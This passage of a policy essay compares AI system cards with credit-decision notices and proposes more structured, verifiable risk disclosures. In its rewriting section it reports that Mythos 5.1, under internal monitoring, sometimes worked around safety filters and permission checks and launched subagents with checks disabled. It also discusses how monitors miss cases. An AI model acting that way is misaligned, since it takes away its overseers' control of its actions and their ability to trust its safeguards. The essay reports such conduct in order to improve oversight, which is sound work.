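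In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that one report can't satisfy everyone. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or customer but probably mean little to an investor. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, so their article isn't independent support for the Partnership's recommendations.) They point to Anthropic's threat intelligence reports, which the company writes for governments, security teams and other AI developers. The September report described a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A security team can use a case like that more easily than a general statement about misuse.

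AI documents pose a different problem from credit letters because they are longer. In a credit letter with four reasons, advice for the applicant can leave no room for evidence a lawyer could use. The Fable 5.1 card, at more than 200 pages, has room for every reader's information, but a non-specialist may never find the relevant part. Even *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary meant to be broadly readable, assumes some familiarity with system cards.

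The Carnegie report is a good model for a layered document. It has an overview for general readers, standalone chapter introductions, and technical detail for people who have to carry out the law. A system card could work the same way, but every added summary is another place where a rating can conflict with the section it is based on.

### Where the comparison weakens

A card describes a system that may have millions of users, while a credit notice describes one applicant's result. Dana Reyes's letter is wrong if inquiries didn't lower her score, but a card that reports a 1 percent rate for some error can be right even if one user sees that error every day. Lenders' methods for ranking an applicant's shortfalls therefore don't transfer directly to cards.

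Outsiders can sometimes test an AI system more easily than a credit scorecard. Dana can't run a thousand invented applicants through her bank's scorecard, but a researcher can send a thousand questions to a public chatbot and count the errors.

AI models also change much faster than scorecards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. The Federal Reserve Board took four years to settle how lenders that used scores should choose their reasons. A developer that released a model every ten weeks would release about 20 in that time. O'Shaughnessy warns that specific rules for explaining models are especially likely to fall behind the technology. A rule that requires developers to state how they chose their benchmarks would last longer than one that requires a particular benchmark, which could be out of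 date within a year.

The largest difference is that readers can check less of what an AI document tells them. Dana can get her credit file for free and see whether the late payment is hers. Someone reading about Anthropic's internal monitoring can't inspect the logs, and only approved users can try Mythos. Even researchers with access to the public version would be testing it with Fable's extra safeguards.

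*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, to let anyone see almost everything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment the researcher can run. That would give outsiders far more access than borrowers have ever had to a credit score. The measure is part of a proposed arms control deal between the United States and China, so a developer could not simply add it to its next card.

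### Too little structure

Credit reasons became generic partly because regulators and vendors standardized them. Ajeya Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR but writes here in a personal capacity, worries about nearly the opposite problem in AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), she argues that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. She considers calls for outsiders to verify companies' claims premature.

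Her argument is about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model behaves well in general or has only been trained to do well on the tests. She also says no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies could then copy and test each other's methods. Independent scientists, who don't profit from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could judge whether an evaluator did a good job or was too friendly to the company. METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face fell somewhat short of this ideal, since METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

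This position differs from the Carnegie report on timing and on how much verification can achieve while the claims are still vague. The report supports letting companies disclose their practices while government bodies verify them, but Ziosi and colleagues also see generating evidence for future policy as a main purpose of SB 53.

The history of credit gives Cotra some support. The Board's early checklist had no box for a bad credit record. A standard list of AI risk statements could have a similar omission, and people understand AI risk far less well than late payments.

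Her criticism fits some parts of a system card better than others. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. That claim is structured enough to check. Developers could now standardize how they report such tests, while leaving the overall judgement about loss of control open to argument.

### Rewriting one statement

A number in Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 shows what better structure could add. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks. In a few cases it also launched subagents (helper copies that carry out part of a task) with those checks turned off. Anthropic reports that this happened in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (single responses from the model), and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather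 than pursue a goal of its own.

The version below is for a reader who sees only the summary. The letters stand for figures and dates that Anthropic would have to fill in.

> We ran an automated monitor over N completions by Mythos 5.1 in internal use from date A to date B. We counted every completion in which the model worked around a safety filter or permission check, or launched a subagent with checks disabled, whether or not this caused harm. We found K cases per million completions. The same monitor found J per million for Mythos 5 on similar work. The monitor caught C percent of the test cases we planted in the logs. Two reviewers separately judged whether the model was trying to finish the user's task, and agreed in R percent of cases. Log L lists every case, and our outside evaluators can inspect it.

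For the AI document, the test is a particular monitor over a particular period. The selection rule is to count every case of the listed kinds, including harmless ones. The comparison point is Mythos 5, and the record is log L.

The extra figures could change how a reader understands the risk. A rate just under 0.01 percent means about 10 cases in 100,000 completions, but about 10,000 cases in 100 million. The monitor's accuracy matters too. If few of its alarms are false, the true rate is roughly

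true rate ≈ observed rate ÷ share of cases caught

If the monitor found cases in 0.008 percent of completions but caught only 40 percent of all cases, the true rate would be about 0.02 percent, twice the limit in the summary. An agent might also need 200 completions for one long task, in which case a rate of 0.01 percent per completion could mean that up to 2 percent of such tasks include a case.

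Some of the extra work would be cheap. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on each of 1,000 cases, they would need about 167 hours in total, or roughly a month's work for one person. Running the same monitor on comparable work by Mythos 5 could cost more, especially if Anthropic had not kept suitable logs. Planting realistic test cases would take skill, and the company would have to repeat some of this work for a new model ten weeks later. The logs may contain employees' confidential work, so Anthropic would need to control who could read them.

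Publishing the figures could also embarrass the company or help an attacker. K might be higher than J, and a journalist would probably report "thousands of cases" rather than "fewer than 0.01%". Competitors would learn from N how heavily Anthropic uses its own model. People trying to misuse the model would learn from a low C that the monitor misses a lot, so Anthropic might reasonably give that figure only to regulators and outside evaluators. SB 53 permits redactions for security reasons.

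A developer also takes on more legal risk by being exact. An evaluator who opened log L and found twice as many cases as Anthropic had reported could show that the published figure was wrong. With only the original summary, the evaluator would first have to ask which completions Anthropic had monitored and what it had counted as a case. An honest and reasonable counting error should still not lead to a penalty under California's law.
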